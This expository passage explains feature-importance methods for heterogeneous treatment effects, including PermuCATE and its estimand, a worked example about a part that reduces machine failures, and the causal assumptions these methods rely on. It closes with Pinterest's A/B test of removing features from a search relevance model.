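Several recent methods apply importance measures to a model of the treatment effect instead of a model of the outcome. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence*, propose one called PermuCATE. It estimates how much each feature contributes to differences in the effect from case to case. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average effect of the treatment among cases with features $x$. PermuCATE works as follows:

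1. On training data, fit a model of $\tau$, and a regression that predicts feature $j$ from the other features.
2. On test data, measure the error of the effect model. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment, so the method compares each prediction with a constructed value whose average among similar cases equals the effect.
3. Shuffle the residuals of feature $j$, as in conditional permutation, and measure the error again.
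4. Take half of the increase in error as the importance of feature $j$.

The result estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\tau(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

the variation in the effect that the other features can't explain. Suppose a part lowers the failure rate by 20 points in old machines and has no effect in new ones. If half of the machines are old and age is unrelated to the other features, age has an importance of 0.01, the variance of an effect that is −0.2 or 0 with equal probability. If the part instead lowered the rate by 20 points in every machine, every feature would have zero importance, including age, even if old machines failed twice as often as new ones. PermuCATE therefore helps a manager decide which machines should get the part, but it doesn't measure the effect of age on failure.

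Paillard and colleagues compared PermuCATE with refit importance for the effect model. In a simulation with six features, three of which changed the treatment effect, both methods approached the correct values, but PermuCATE needed smaller samples to detect those three. It was also better at finding the relevant features in a dataset of 747 children with 25 real characteristics and simulated outcomes.

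These methods still need the usual causal assumptions. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), which adapts Shapley values and other measures, assumes consistency, positivity and treatment that is as good as random given the recorded features. It suggests that such tests can help decide whether to measure a variable in future patients. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) warns that methods based on $\tau(x)$ can miss differences in the effect if the features responsible are missing from the data or badly measured. A manager could then wrongly conclude that the part works equally well on every machine.

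### Removing a feature from a live ranking

Changing a feature on the machines and removing its column from the ranking model are different interventions, and one can matter when the other doesn't:

| Feature | Change in failures from changing it on the machines, without inspections | Change in failures from removing it from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, with wear unrecorded | None | 48 more per site |
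| Load, with wear recorded | 96 fewer per site if all loads are light | None |

The 48 extra failures are the same as in the earlier case of scrambled readings, where inspections prevent 75% of failures.

To measure the effect of removing vibration from the model, the company could randomly assign each site to use either the current model or one retrained without vibration, then compare the number of failures in the two groups. It should randomize sites rather than machines, because the model ranks a whole site at once. Internet companies run the same kind of experiment, called an A/B test, by assigning users or searches to different versions of a system.

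Pinterest's search model shows why this step matters. The model used 111 features to predict how relevant a Pin is to a search, and the company considered removing 32, 48 or 59 of them. When Arun and colleagues retrained the model without each set, accuracy on a test set labeled by people changed by at most 0.0011, and a separate error measure improved each time.

Pinterest then tested all three retrained models on live traffic. None showed a statistically significant drop in the relevance of search results, either overall or for US and non-US users separately, and all three processed searches faster. But removing 59 features worsened a secondary guardrail, one of the additional measures that a new version must not harm. Pinterest instead launched the version without 48 features, which had 2.3% fewer trainable parameters and could handle 2% more traffic.

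Arun and colleagues do not name the guardrail or report the size of the change, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was or whether it arose by chance. The experiment also can't show which features were responsible. The rejected version lacked 11 features that the launched one kept, but the harm could have come from removing some of those 11 together with other features. This didn't matter for Pinterest's decision, because the company only had to choose which version to deploy. Arun and colleagues say their system puts such decisions ahead of "full causal attribution".
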